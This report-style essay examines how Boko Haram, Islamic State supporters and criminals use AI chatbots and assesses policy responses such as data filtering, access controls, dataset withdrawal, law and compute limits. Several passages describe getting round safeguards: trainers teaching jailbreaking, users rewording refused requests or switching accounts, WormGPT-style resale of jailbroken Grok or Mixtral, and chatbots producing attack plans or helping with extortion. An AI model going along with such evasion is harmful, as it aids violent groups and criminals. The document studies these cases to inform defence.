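Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in north-east Nigeria, has set up AI teams, paid for subscriptions and taught its commanders to use the software. Former members who described this work named six AI systems, all chatbots from large companies: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Their accounts come from Antonia Juelich's *God has helped us, and so will AI*, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* calls it the first field study of how an active terrorist organisation adopts AI. According to the study, the organisation mainly asked questions of models that others had built.

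### Inside Boko Haram's AI teams

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. She told France 24 that she had needed almost a decade of work on the group to win enough trust (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026). The interviewees came from both of the movement's rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State. Their accounts cover 2023 and 2024, except for one person who could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

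Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives came to their camps to teach selected commanders. One session had 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters, and a former member remembered a trainer using a projector to show how a chatbot worked. The trainers handed out laptops, set up accounts and helped later when a chatbot refused to answer. They also taught jailbreaking, or wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The JAS faction received training through different contacts.

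Both factions then set up their own AI teams. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives their size as 5 to 20 people, and The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the members came from senior operational and technical jobs, including engineering and bomb-making. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots, so they sent questions to a commander or the AI team, who sent back the answers.

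The teams asked chatbots for help with planning attacks, repairing weapons, making explosives, managing supplies and avoiding detection. After attacks, they asked what had gone wrong. Some questions would have looked harmless to a chatbot's developer. When the army dug trenches around its bases, for example, fighters who had seen motorcycles jump in a film asked how to do it, then practised until they could. If a chatbot refused, trained users reworded the request, changed accounts or tried a different company's product.

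Meta and DeepSeek also release the weights of some of their models, so the group could in principle have run one privately, but the talk of subscriptions and blocked accounts suggests that it mostly used hosted versions. These require very little skill. One former member quoted by ADF Magazine said users could type or speak their questions.

Chatbot subscriptions are also cheap. A basic plan commonly cost $20 a month in 2024, so a large team of 20 would pay $4,800 a year. That is less than the $6,900 the Tsinghua team spent on the final run of Puro-2B, a model far weaker than any of the chatbots Boko Haram used.

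The group needed to learn only the basics, such as how to open an account and phrase a question, and allies taught it in person. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI now spreads between armed groups by the same routes as knowledge of weapons and drones. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group needed a training dataset, and public courses on building models would have been of little use to its commanders.

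### How much the testimony can establish

The interviews are good evidence that the teams and the training existed. Two rival factions with different trainers gave similar accounts, and Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, which gave Juelich some chance to catch contradictions. Graig Klein, who studies international terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported early findings from Klein's own research.

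The fighters' accounts are weaker evidence about how much the chatbots helped. Because access was limited, many fighters must have heard the AI's advice from a commander, who could have mixed it with other advice or cited the AI to justify a decision already made. One former fighter said that the group had sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense, but the group could have learned this from the losses alone. Visiting trainers may also have taught the fighters skills that had nothing to do with chatbots.

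According to HSToday, Juelich does not measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. But ASIS International quotes a bolder claim from her report, that gains in recruitment, intelligence, buying parts and secure communication together allowed operations "impossible with any single enhancement alone". Such a combined effect is even harder to attribute to AI, since no interviewee can know how an operation would have gone without one of the gains.

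Former members hoping to return to civilian life also have reason to play down what they did, while someone who ran an AI team may exaggerate its importance. All 27 had left the movement and agreed to talk, so they may differ from the people who stayed.

Other records could settle some of these questions. AI companies can see suspicious behaviour on their own services, and intelligence agencies have classified reports. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist interviewed in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), says nobody can currently combine this information. She proposes a centre where company representatives and government officials with security clearance could do so.

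The accounts are also two or three years old, and AI companies say that their safeguards have improved since 2024. Recent tests cast some doubt on this. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, gave chatbots requests drawn from real terrorism cases, and the chatbots refused only 57% of the time. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. A plan that looks viable to an investigator may still fail if an amateur tries it. But as long as hosted chatbots answer such requests, a group has little reason to download a model, let alone train one.

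### What Islamic State tells its supporters about AI

The guides to AI that Islamic State's supporters have written show how advanced their interests are. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke trace the first to August 2023, when an unofficial pro-Islamic State media outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. They find that new technology usually reaches Islamic State through supporters, who experiment with it before the group approves the results in its official propaganda.

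In June 2025 an article in the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim. The magazine soon retracted the word "duty", reportedly after other jihadists mocked it, but kept the rest of the article. The article dealt mostly with chatbots and privacy, and recommended a chatbot whose maker promises not to collect personal data. Another article suggested using AI for translation, media campaigns and ideas for a modest fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke judge that the writers understood little about how the technology works. They also tested one passage that urged readers to learn about AI, and detection software rated it as entirely machine-written.

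On a private Islamic State chat server in April 2026, Broekaert and Clarke found supporters recommending open-weight models that run on a home computer. One explained that a company such as OpenAI might report their questions to the police, and another said they had used such a model to write code. Both were talking about running an existing model.

Users on the same server discussed explosives, cyberattacks and code for armed drones. In the drone discussion, they proposed having a chatbot write the code but did not share any. Broekaert and Clarke could not tell whether anyone had acted on these discussions. They also want more evidence before accepting that fighters in the Sahel use open-source models to modify drones.

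### Where the analysts disagree

Until recently, researchers mostly judged terrorists' use of AI from what the groups left online. Groups publish their propaganda but hide their planning, so the online record was bound to make AI look like a propaganda tool. In June 2025 GNET wrote that terrorist groups in Africa were beginning to use AI "with little sophistication". If Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP's commanders had been attending training sessions for about two years by then.

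Some of the dispute over evidence comes from confusing the use of AI with its effect. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, repeats a complaint that claims in this field often rest on worst-case speculation instead of demonstrated use. Juelich has now demonstrated use, and Byman, who edited her December essay, wrote in its introduction that AI had made Boko Haram deadlier. The sceptics' stronger argument is that hardly anyone has measured the effect, and the interviews do not change that.

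Court cases and arrests have the same weakness. As people use chatbots in place of search engines, chatbots will turn up in more investigations whether or not they make anyone more dangerous. A review of terrorist plots summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) found that the number involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025. That April, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser who had discussed attacks with ChatGPT, but investigators found no imminent plot. After a bombing in Delhi that November, Indian investigators said that the main suspect had learned about explosives from both ChatGPT and YouTube.

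Broekaert and Clarke argue that few cases are known because many foiled plots never become public. Their argument is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't establish that there are unknown cases.

Analysts also differ about who gains most. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, expects the gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic" and more relevant to lone attackers than to organised groups, according to Computer Weekly. CSIS also expects low-level attackers to become modestly more competent. The same advice should improve a lone attacker's chances more than Boko Haram's, because the group already had bomb-makers and experienced commanders, while a lone attacker has nobody else to ask.

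The Nigerian accounts complicate this. An organisation can pay for several services, bring in teachers and share a successful jailbreak with the whole team, whereas a lone user has to discover each trick and may lose their only account. A group that fights constantly can also use a small improvement many times. CSIS makes this last point itself, so its forecast is closer to Juelich's than the difference in tone suggests.

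They differ more on rare, very large attacks. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for her study. Some of her interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group has so far used AI for conventional ones. She argues that attention to mass-casualty weapons has distracted from the everyday help that chatbots already provide.

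History partly supports the sceptics. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical and biological weapons around the turn of the century without showing that it could use them in a serious attack. Researchers still can't confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, though American presidents have warned about terrorist cyberattacks since at least 2009. Terrorists mostly choose cheap, dependable methods, and CSIS calculates that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade. This could change as the tools improve, but it is a reason to ask for evidence of capability as well as interest.

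There is much less disagreement about where terrorists will get their AI. CSIS expects them to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open tools instead of developing advanced systems themselves. It counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face on 26 May 2026. Many must be altered copies of the same few originals, so the real choice is narrower, but a group that wants to run its own model clearly has plenty to download.

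### Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminals have their own market for AI products, and some sellers claim to offer specially built models. Security researchers who examined the products behind these claims have usually found that they run on models someone else built.

The best-known product is WormGPT, which the security company SlashNext described in July 2023. Its seller offered it on a hacking forum as a chatbot without ChatGPT's restrictions, from about €60 a month. The seller said it was EleutherAI's GPT-J, fine-tuned on data about malicious software, but kept the data secret, so the only evidence for this claim is the seller's own advertising.

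Public training data reached criminals indirectly in this case, through GPT-J, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile. After journalists took an interest, the seller closed the service within weeks and told customers that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work at least as well.

Other sellers used existing models without fine-tuning them themselves. Researchers at Indiana University studied 212 malicious services based on language models in 2023 and identified eight models behind them. These included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and versions of open-weight models from which other people had already removed the safeguards. In 2024 the security company Trend Micro concluded that criminals had largely given up trying to train their own models and were selling jailbroken access to existing ones.

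| Product | What the seller offered | What researchers found behind it |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | A chatbot trained on malware data | GPT-J, with fine-tuning that only the seller vouched for |
| Two later products also called WormGPT (2024 and 2025) | Uncensored chatbots | xAI's Grok in one and Mistral's open-weight Mixtral in the other, both with jailbreaking instructions |
| Xanthorox (2025) | A purpose-built AI system on private servers | Several commercial products, including Google's Gemini |

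The security company Cato Networks identified the models behind the two later WormGPTs by prompting the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions. Google's security researchers published an analysis of Xanthorox in early 2026. Both companies found that the sellers had added little more than a name, a chat window and some instructions.

Sellers have a reason to advertise their product as their own model, since a customer who knew it was Grok with a paragraph of instructions might not pay for it. The security company Kaspersky also found websites that offered access to WormGPT but seemed designed only to take the buyer's money.

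More ambitious criminals can use ordinary AI products. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Another, who seemed unable to write the harder parts of a ransomware program without Claude, was selling finished versions for $400 to $1,200. In these cases a hosted model supplied the programming skill, so the criminals didn't have to learn it from a course.

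Boko Haram and the criminal sellers both used existing AI models, but for different reasons. Boko Haram wanted answers and got them from hosted chatbots, while the sellers found that a jailbreak or a free set of weights was enough to make a product they could sell.

### Harmful models that people have trained

People have occasionally trained models for harmful or provocative purposes, and in at least one case they used public data. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on about 134 million posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racism. Academics had published the posts as a research dataset. Kilcher then let copies of the model post more than 30,000 messages on the same board in a few days. Hugging Face later blocked downloads of the model.

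Kilcher's project shows what a malicious group with one competent programmer could do, although he wasn't part of an extremist group and meant it partly as a prank. The dataset was useful because it saved the work of collecting years of posts, and because few released models wrote in the style of those posts. A chatbot with its safeguards removed can now imitate that style from a few examples, so the same dataset would add less today.

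Criminals have also trained narrow systems. In 2017 police in the Chinese city of Shaoxing broke up a service called Kuaia, which read captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep automated programs out. Its operators had trained a neural network to read them, and their customers used the service to break into other people's accounts. Conditions were close to ideal for building a system instead of borrowing one, because no company was selling a product that did this for thieves, the network could be small, and every captcha that a person had already solved was a labelled example. But the examples came from the websites under attack, so the gang had little use for a public dataset.

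No criminal or armed group in these cases pretrained a general language model from open data. WormGPT comes closest, but its seller claimed only to have fine-tuned someone else's model.

### What a missing case can show

How much to read into that depends on whether anyone would have noticed. Suppose that a group either has or hasn't trained a general model, and that if it has, the chance of researchers finding out is *d*. If they report nothing, then by Bayes' rule

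odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − *d*)

Sellers have to advertise, and security companies read the forums and buy the products. If that makes *d* about 0.9, a lack of reports reduces the odds to a tenth of what they were. For a covert group that keeps a model to itself, *d* might be only 0.2, and a lack of reports would reduce the odds by just a fifth. Both values are guesses, but they show why readers can learn much more from the record about models for sale than about private ones.

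Large secret projects are less likely to have escaped notice than small ones. Fine-tuning a small open-weight model leaves few traces, so groups may well have done it without anyone knowing. Pretraining on the scale of SmolLM3 is harder to hide, because a group would have to buy or rent hundreds of chips and find people who could keep them running, and any supplier or recruit might reveal the project.

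Training a general model is harder than other ways of getting a better one, even for a gang with good programmers. So even if no malicious group has trained one, that is better evidence of what these groups find worthwhile than of what they can do.

Lack of ability probably matters as well, at least for armed groups. Their technical people tend to be few and in constant danger. Broekaert and Clarke recount that Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 because so many of its engineers had died. A project to train a model would also depend on a handful of specialists, and much of their knowledge would be tacit. The skill of using a chatbot spreads more easily through a group. Boko Haram's factions have teams that teach it to others, so the loss of one person matters less.

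### What would signal a change

The first sign would probably be a broader move from hosted chatbots to downloaded ones. Conversations on Islamic State's chat server suggest that some supporters have begun to switch. Better safeguards on hosted chatbots would lead more of them to download free open-weight models long before leading anyone to pretrain a model.

Several kinds of evidence would suggest that a group was building its own AI system. Researchers have so far matched several criminal chatbots to known models, so one that matched nothing released or sold would deserve attention, though investigators would first need to rule out a heavily altered open model. Captured laptops could hold training code and large datasets instead of chat logs. Foreign trainers might start to teach fine-tuning or data preparation instead of the prompting that Juelich's interviewees remember being taught.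 Armed groups already recruit engineers, but a search for people with experience of training models would be new, and so would an attempt to rent many chips for several weeks under a false name.

Groups could start by building their own narrow systems, which need much less data, computing power and expertise than general ones. If a group collected its own labelled pictures or recordings, that would show it wanted something no released model provides. The freelance drone team in Russia, which had battlefield footage, was already close to doing this.

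## What restricting data or teaching could achieve

Criminals and armed groups have so far made little use of public training data or of courses on building models, so restricting either would have prevented few of the known cases. Restrictions might still be worthwhile if these groups start to build their own systems, or in fields where the data is both scarce and dangerous. They would also hinder everyone else who uses the same datasets and courses.

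### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness as several separate choices, since a developer can publish more or less of its code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. Bostrom expected more openness to do good in the short run, because copying an idea or a program costs almost nothing and lets more people benefit from it. In the longer run, companies might invest less in research they couldn't keep to themselves. But some would still publish, to attract researchers who want a reputation or to sell a related product, as NVIDIA does with its datasets and chips.

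Bostrom worried mainly that sharing code and science would tighten the race to build very advanced AI and tempt developers to skip safety work, a concern that has little to do with criminals. On misuse, Bostrom suggested exceptions for material with a specific harmful application, such as code for autonomous weapons, but noted that basic AI research is seldom so specific. A course on training language models and a trillion tokens of web text are similarly general, while a table of measurements showing how mutations change a virus is much more specific.

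Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out conditions for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker gains only if they can apply the material and would not have obtained it anyway. Roughly, for an attacker of a given ability,

chance that publication makes the difference = chance of being able to use it × chance of not getting it otherwise

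Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Invented numbers can illustrate why. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of being able to use some material and a 95% chance of not getting it without publication. The chance that publication makes the difference is the product of the two, about 5%. For an expert with chances of 95% and 10%, it is about 10%, but for someone in between, with 60% and 70%, it is 42%.

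Publication helps defenders if it leads them to a remedy they can distribute easily. That often happens with software flaws, because a company can write a patch and send it to every user. But many harmful uses of AI exploit social habits. Criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, and no patch can remove people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they consider only security and leave out the other benefits of publication.

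They mention datasets only in passing and don't discuss tutorials, but their conditions apply to both.

| Condition | General web text | Specialist laboratory data | Tutorials and training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Yes, from Common Crawl and existing copies | Often not, without a laboratory | Yes, from many courses or an AI agent |
| Could they use it? | Only with a lot of computing power | With less computing power, but expert knowledge | Yes, if they can program a little |
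| Would it help defenders? | Yes, by showing what models learn from | Yes, in work on vaccines and treatments | Yes, by training security staff |

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 shows how easily others can replace general training text. The company held back the larger versions for months because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake writing, and it never published the training data. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model to show that a malicious actor could do the same. The students had to collect their own text. It became OpenWebText, the oldest dataset in the 2026 comparison of data and recipes. Withholding the data delayed the students by about six months, but they were well trained, and a gang might have taken much longer.

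Tutorials and datasets help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that code is most useful to less capable people, since experts can write their own from the paper, and that weights are most useful to people who can't afford training. By the same reasoning, tutorials mostly help people with little skill, while a large dataset helps people who have chips and skill but no way to collect the data. Few malicious groups are in the second group.

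Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers who are considering a release to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, and reject the excuse, often given, that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. This is a useful correction to the marginal-effect framework, under which each of ten similar datasets adds nothing because the other nine exist. But even a decision by the whole field would do little to restrict web text, because the web and the finished models would remain. Nobody could organise every teacher and blogger who explains how to train a model, either. Far fewer laboratories measure the properties of dangerous viruses, so a common rule for them is at least conceivable.

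### Filtering hazardous material before release

A dataset's publisher or a model's developer can remove hazardous documents before training, so that the model never learns what they contain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most thorough public test of this approach. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, most of them from the public DCLM dataset. By the six-fold rule, that takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model, about a third more than Puro-2B.

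The filter has two stages. The first keeps any document containing fewer than two words from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. This stage needs little compute and cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then identifies which of the remaining documents are actually about hazardous biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model, although the whole filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half.

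The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document that the word list flags, which is 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in that final stage, they removed only 5.0%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. Discarding harmless documents would mostly affect people who study ordinary virology or medicine.

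The team measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46% on the original test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version, which never showed them the choices side by side. The team found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

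The filtered models also withstood tampering far better than models with ordinary safeguards. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, and a few hundred steps of further training can remove them. The filtered models still resisted tampering after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the main alternative safeguard. Training models on deliberately false biology failed to improve on filtering and often raised their test scores.

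O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run more. They think good specialist data may be harder to get. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and those are only a harmless stand-in for hazardous material. If they are right, filtering the large datasets works best when the small specialist ones are also hard to obtain.

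Filtering also has limits. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user supplies, although a user who has that information could also read it without the model. The experiment covered one subject and fairly weak models, so it doesn't show how filtering would affect a model near the frontier. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for very narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as abusive language. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had little effect. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can limit hacking skills, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

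Developers of biological models have tried the simpler approach of leaving out whole categories of organisms. The Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the training data for its genome model Evo 2. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the model then did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses function. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a model that generates proteins, also noticeably reduced its scores on virus-related tests.

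These results are good evidence that a biological model's abilities depend on its data. The exclusions also make the models worse for vaccine designers, who need the same predictions. And when one developer excludes data from a model, other developers can still train on it.

### Restricting who can download the data

Biosecurity researchers have proposed restricting access to the most hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues divide biological data into five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it.

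| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits such as the ability to spread to new species, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people |
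| 4 | What makes such traits stronger than in nature, in viruses that could cause human pandemics |

Level 0 would stay open to everyone, and controls would become stricter with each level. A provider could verify users, limit how much each one downloads, keep tamper-proof records and watch for odd behaviour, such as a large download shortly before someone leaves a job. For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computer system called a trusted research environment. The data would never leave that system, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Model weights trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside.

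OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse English health records in this way. But nobody has shown that such a system can support training large AI models, which may need special clusters of chips. Some other tools are also immature. Hidden marks used to trace a leaked dataset to its source are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and software that looks for suspicious users will raise false alarms until it has a good record of normal behaviour.

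The proposal would mainly stop people who lack a laboratory from training models on new measurements of dangerous traits. It focuses on new data because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. Restricting the measurements would achieve much less if genetic sequences alone turn out to be enough to predict how a virus behaves, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models already predict viral fitness this way. A laboratory in a country without such rules could also publish similar data.

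The most serious drawback would be delay in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, asks how the tiers would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which addresses much of the concern. But somebody would still have to recognise the outbreak and approve the exemption, and any delay would come in the first few weeks, when scientists know least about the pathogen and have the greatest need to share data.

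Restrictions could also make some data easier to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that American biological data is scattered among incompatible systems, and proposes a more modern system that includes managed access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, recommends similar controls for software in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), with levels of risk for each tool and criteria for who is a legitimate user. But someone has to pay for the checks every year, and a company can do that more easily than the university groups that build most biological models.

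For ordinary text or images, access controls would be either weak or very expensive. A form that requires an employer's name deters casual users but not people willing to lie. Verifying the identity of every student who wants FineWeb-Edu would cost a great deal and restrict only text that is already on the open web.

Governments sometimes control access to teaching. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign postgraduates to get clearance before studying subjects with military uses. The scheme works because a university knows who its students are and can refuse them a place in the laboratory. A publisher can't identify or turn away the readers of a free course that requires no account.

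### Withdrawing a dataset after release

LAION-5B is the best-documented case of a dataset being withdrawn. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that some of its links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, deleted the copies it could reach and urged everyone else to delete or clean theirs. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist only the day before the report came out.

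Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada gave LAION 16.2 million hashes (short digital fingerprints) of known abuse images and links. LAION compared them with hashes it had computed for its own dataset in 2023, so nobody had to open a suspect image. Checking all 5.8 billion links by eye would have been impossible, and often illegal. With further hashes from Thiel, the search found 2,236 matches, or about one link in 2.6 million. Many of those links were probably dead by the time of the search.

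LAION published the cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after eight months' work. It has 5.5 billion links, and users must state their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download it. People who still hold the original can compare it with the new version and delete the links that LAION removed. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless ones.

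This worked well as a repair, because new users get a safer dataset and anyone else who collects images from the web can use the method. It could never have denied people the data, because LAION had no power over copies on other people's machines, and models trained on the original were already in use. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B, although its creators had advised against using it in finished products without careful study. Another public dataset, CommonPool, draws on the same source as LAION-5B and overlaps with it substantially.

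Other withdrawals have been less effective. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes research on three large image collections that their creators had retracted. Two of these, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces and a Duke University set for tracking pedestrians, remained widely available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets. Months after the retractions, researchers had used the withdrawn collections hundreds of times in published papers. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls such collections "zombie datasets" and cites six that stayed in use.

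People keep using withdrawn datasets partly because withdrawals are poorly communicated. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) finds that there is no standard way to withdraw a dataset, and that creators often give no reason and don't tell people to stop using it. Better notices would influence universities and companies, which care about their reputations, but not someone who wants the data for a crime.

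Withdrawing datasets can also make problems harder to find. If publishers conclude that only open datasets get into trouble, they will release fewer of them for outsiders to inspect. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because it was public. Stability AI describes the data behind a later model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, only as a wide variety of synthetic and filtered public data, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may explain this vagueness.

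Taking down tutorials would achieve even less. Copies would survive, as they do with datasets, and language models have already learned from the originals. The skill that Claude Opus 5.5 showed in *Singularity-Bench* is stored in the model's weights, so it would remain even if every course on the web were deleted.

### What the law permits

American export controls restrict what people may send abroad, including technical knowledge, but they generally do not cover information that is open to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination," according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, lists a "computer-readable dataset" among the things people may submit for publication under this exemption. The bureau's section on fundamental research also exempts results that researchers intend to publish. COGR's *Overview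 of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* lists educational information as a further exemption, and today's rules still exempt instruction in a university's regular courses.

The exemption for published material excludes files used to produce firearms and some encryption software, so the government can restrict published material when it chooses to. It has made no such exception for AI datasets or lessons. A dataset with access controls may lose the exemption because its users can't pass it on freely, so a cautious publisher could face more legal work than one who posts everything openly.

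A ban on teaching would face constitutional limits in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is intended, and likely, to produce imminent lawless action. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Neither case settles whether a law against AI tutorials would be constitutional, but courts would probably strike down a general ban.

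Congress has instead written laws that depend on the teacher's intent and the student's identity. It is a federal crime to teach someone to make a bomb while intending or knowing that they will use it for a violent crime. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training listed terrorist organisations, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. Someone under American jurisdiction would break that law by teaching Boko Haram's commanders to use a chatbot, but generally not by independently posting the same lesson for the public. At least in principle, these laws can cover the visiting trainers in Juelich's account without restricting ordinary courses.

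The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the developers of models. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to publish a summary of its training content and adopt a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from some of the technical documentation requirements, but they must still publish the summary and adopt the copyright policy. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

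The Act does not require a licence to publish a dataset or a course. The summaries may help outsiders check what data companies have used, but they are too general to rebuild a dataset from. A gang that trains a model for its own use, without putting it on the market, is unlikely to publish a summary, and nobody would know to ask for one.

The main proposals before the US Congress also concern models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.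 Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

None of the three is law, and none is mainly about datasets or teaching. They could still affect people who build from public materials, because a university consortium that trained a sufficiently advanced model on public data would presumably face the same tests as a company.

### Controlling computing power instead

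Controlling chips avoids some of these difficulties, because a chip can't be copied like a file and only a few companies can make the best ones. Governments can restrict exports, as the United States has done with advanced chips for China since 2022. They can also require developers to report large training runs, or require cloud companies to identify their customers, as the Commerce Department proposed for foreign customers in January 2024.

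Such rules could catch a run like SmolLM3's but would miss almost everything that malicious groups have done or would find worthwhile. Adapting a model or training a narrow one takes too little computing to stand out. Even Puro-2B used less than a fifth of 10²³ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked American reporting rule for biological models. Reaching that threshold would cost about $130,000 on rented H100s by the method in the Puro-2B paper, so a group with less money would stay below it.

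Better methods also erode any fixed threshold. If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, a model as good as one that takes 10²³ FLOP to train today will take 2.8 × 10²¹ in two years, which is well within Puro-2B's budget. At the slower rate of 1.57-fold a year from the small experiments, it would take about 4 × 10²². Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the rules and require more inspectors.

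The burden would fall mainly on legitimate users. Cloud customers would lose some privacy, and researchers in countries under export controls would pay more or wait longer for chips. A university that can't get a large allocation is also less able to find an alternative than a company with its own data centres.

Very large general models need many chips, so restricting chips is the better way to limit the danger from them. Restricting data is better when rare and specific information makes a small model dangerous, as might happen in biology. Neither approach does much to stop someone from training a narrow system on common photographs with a home computer.

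### What openness gives, and to whom

Open data lets universities repeat and check one another's work, which is one reason LAION gives for publishing its data. Its datasets let researchers rebuild OpenAI's CLIP and study how it improved with more data and computing power.

Safety researchers rely on the same openness. O'Brien and colleagues could compare filtered and unfiltered models because DCLM was public, and they released their models so that others could study how missing knowledge shows up inside a network. Thiel's audit relied on LAION's list of links. Casper and colleagues say that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. Restricting all open data would therefore weaken some of the research that helps governments judge which restrictions are useful.

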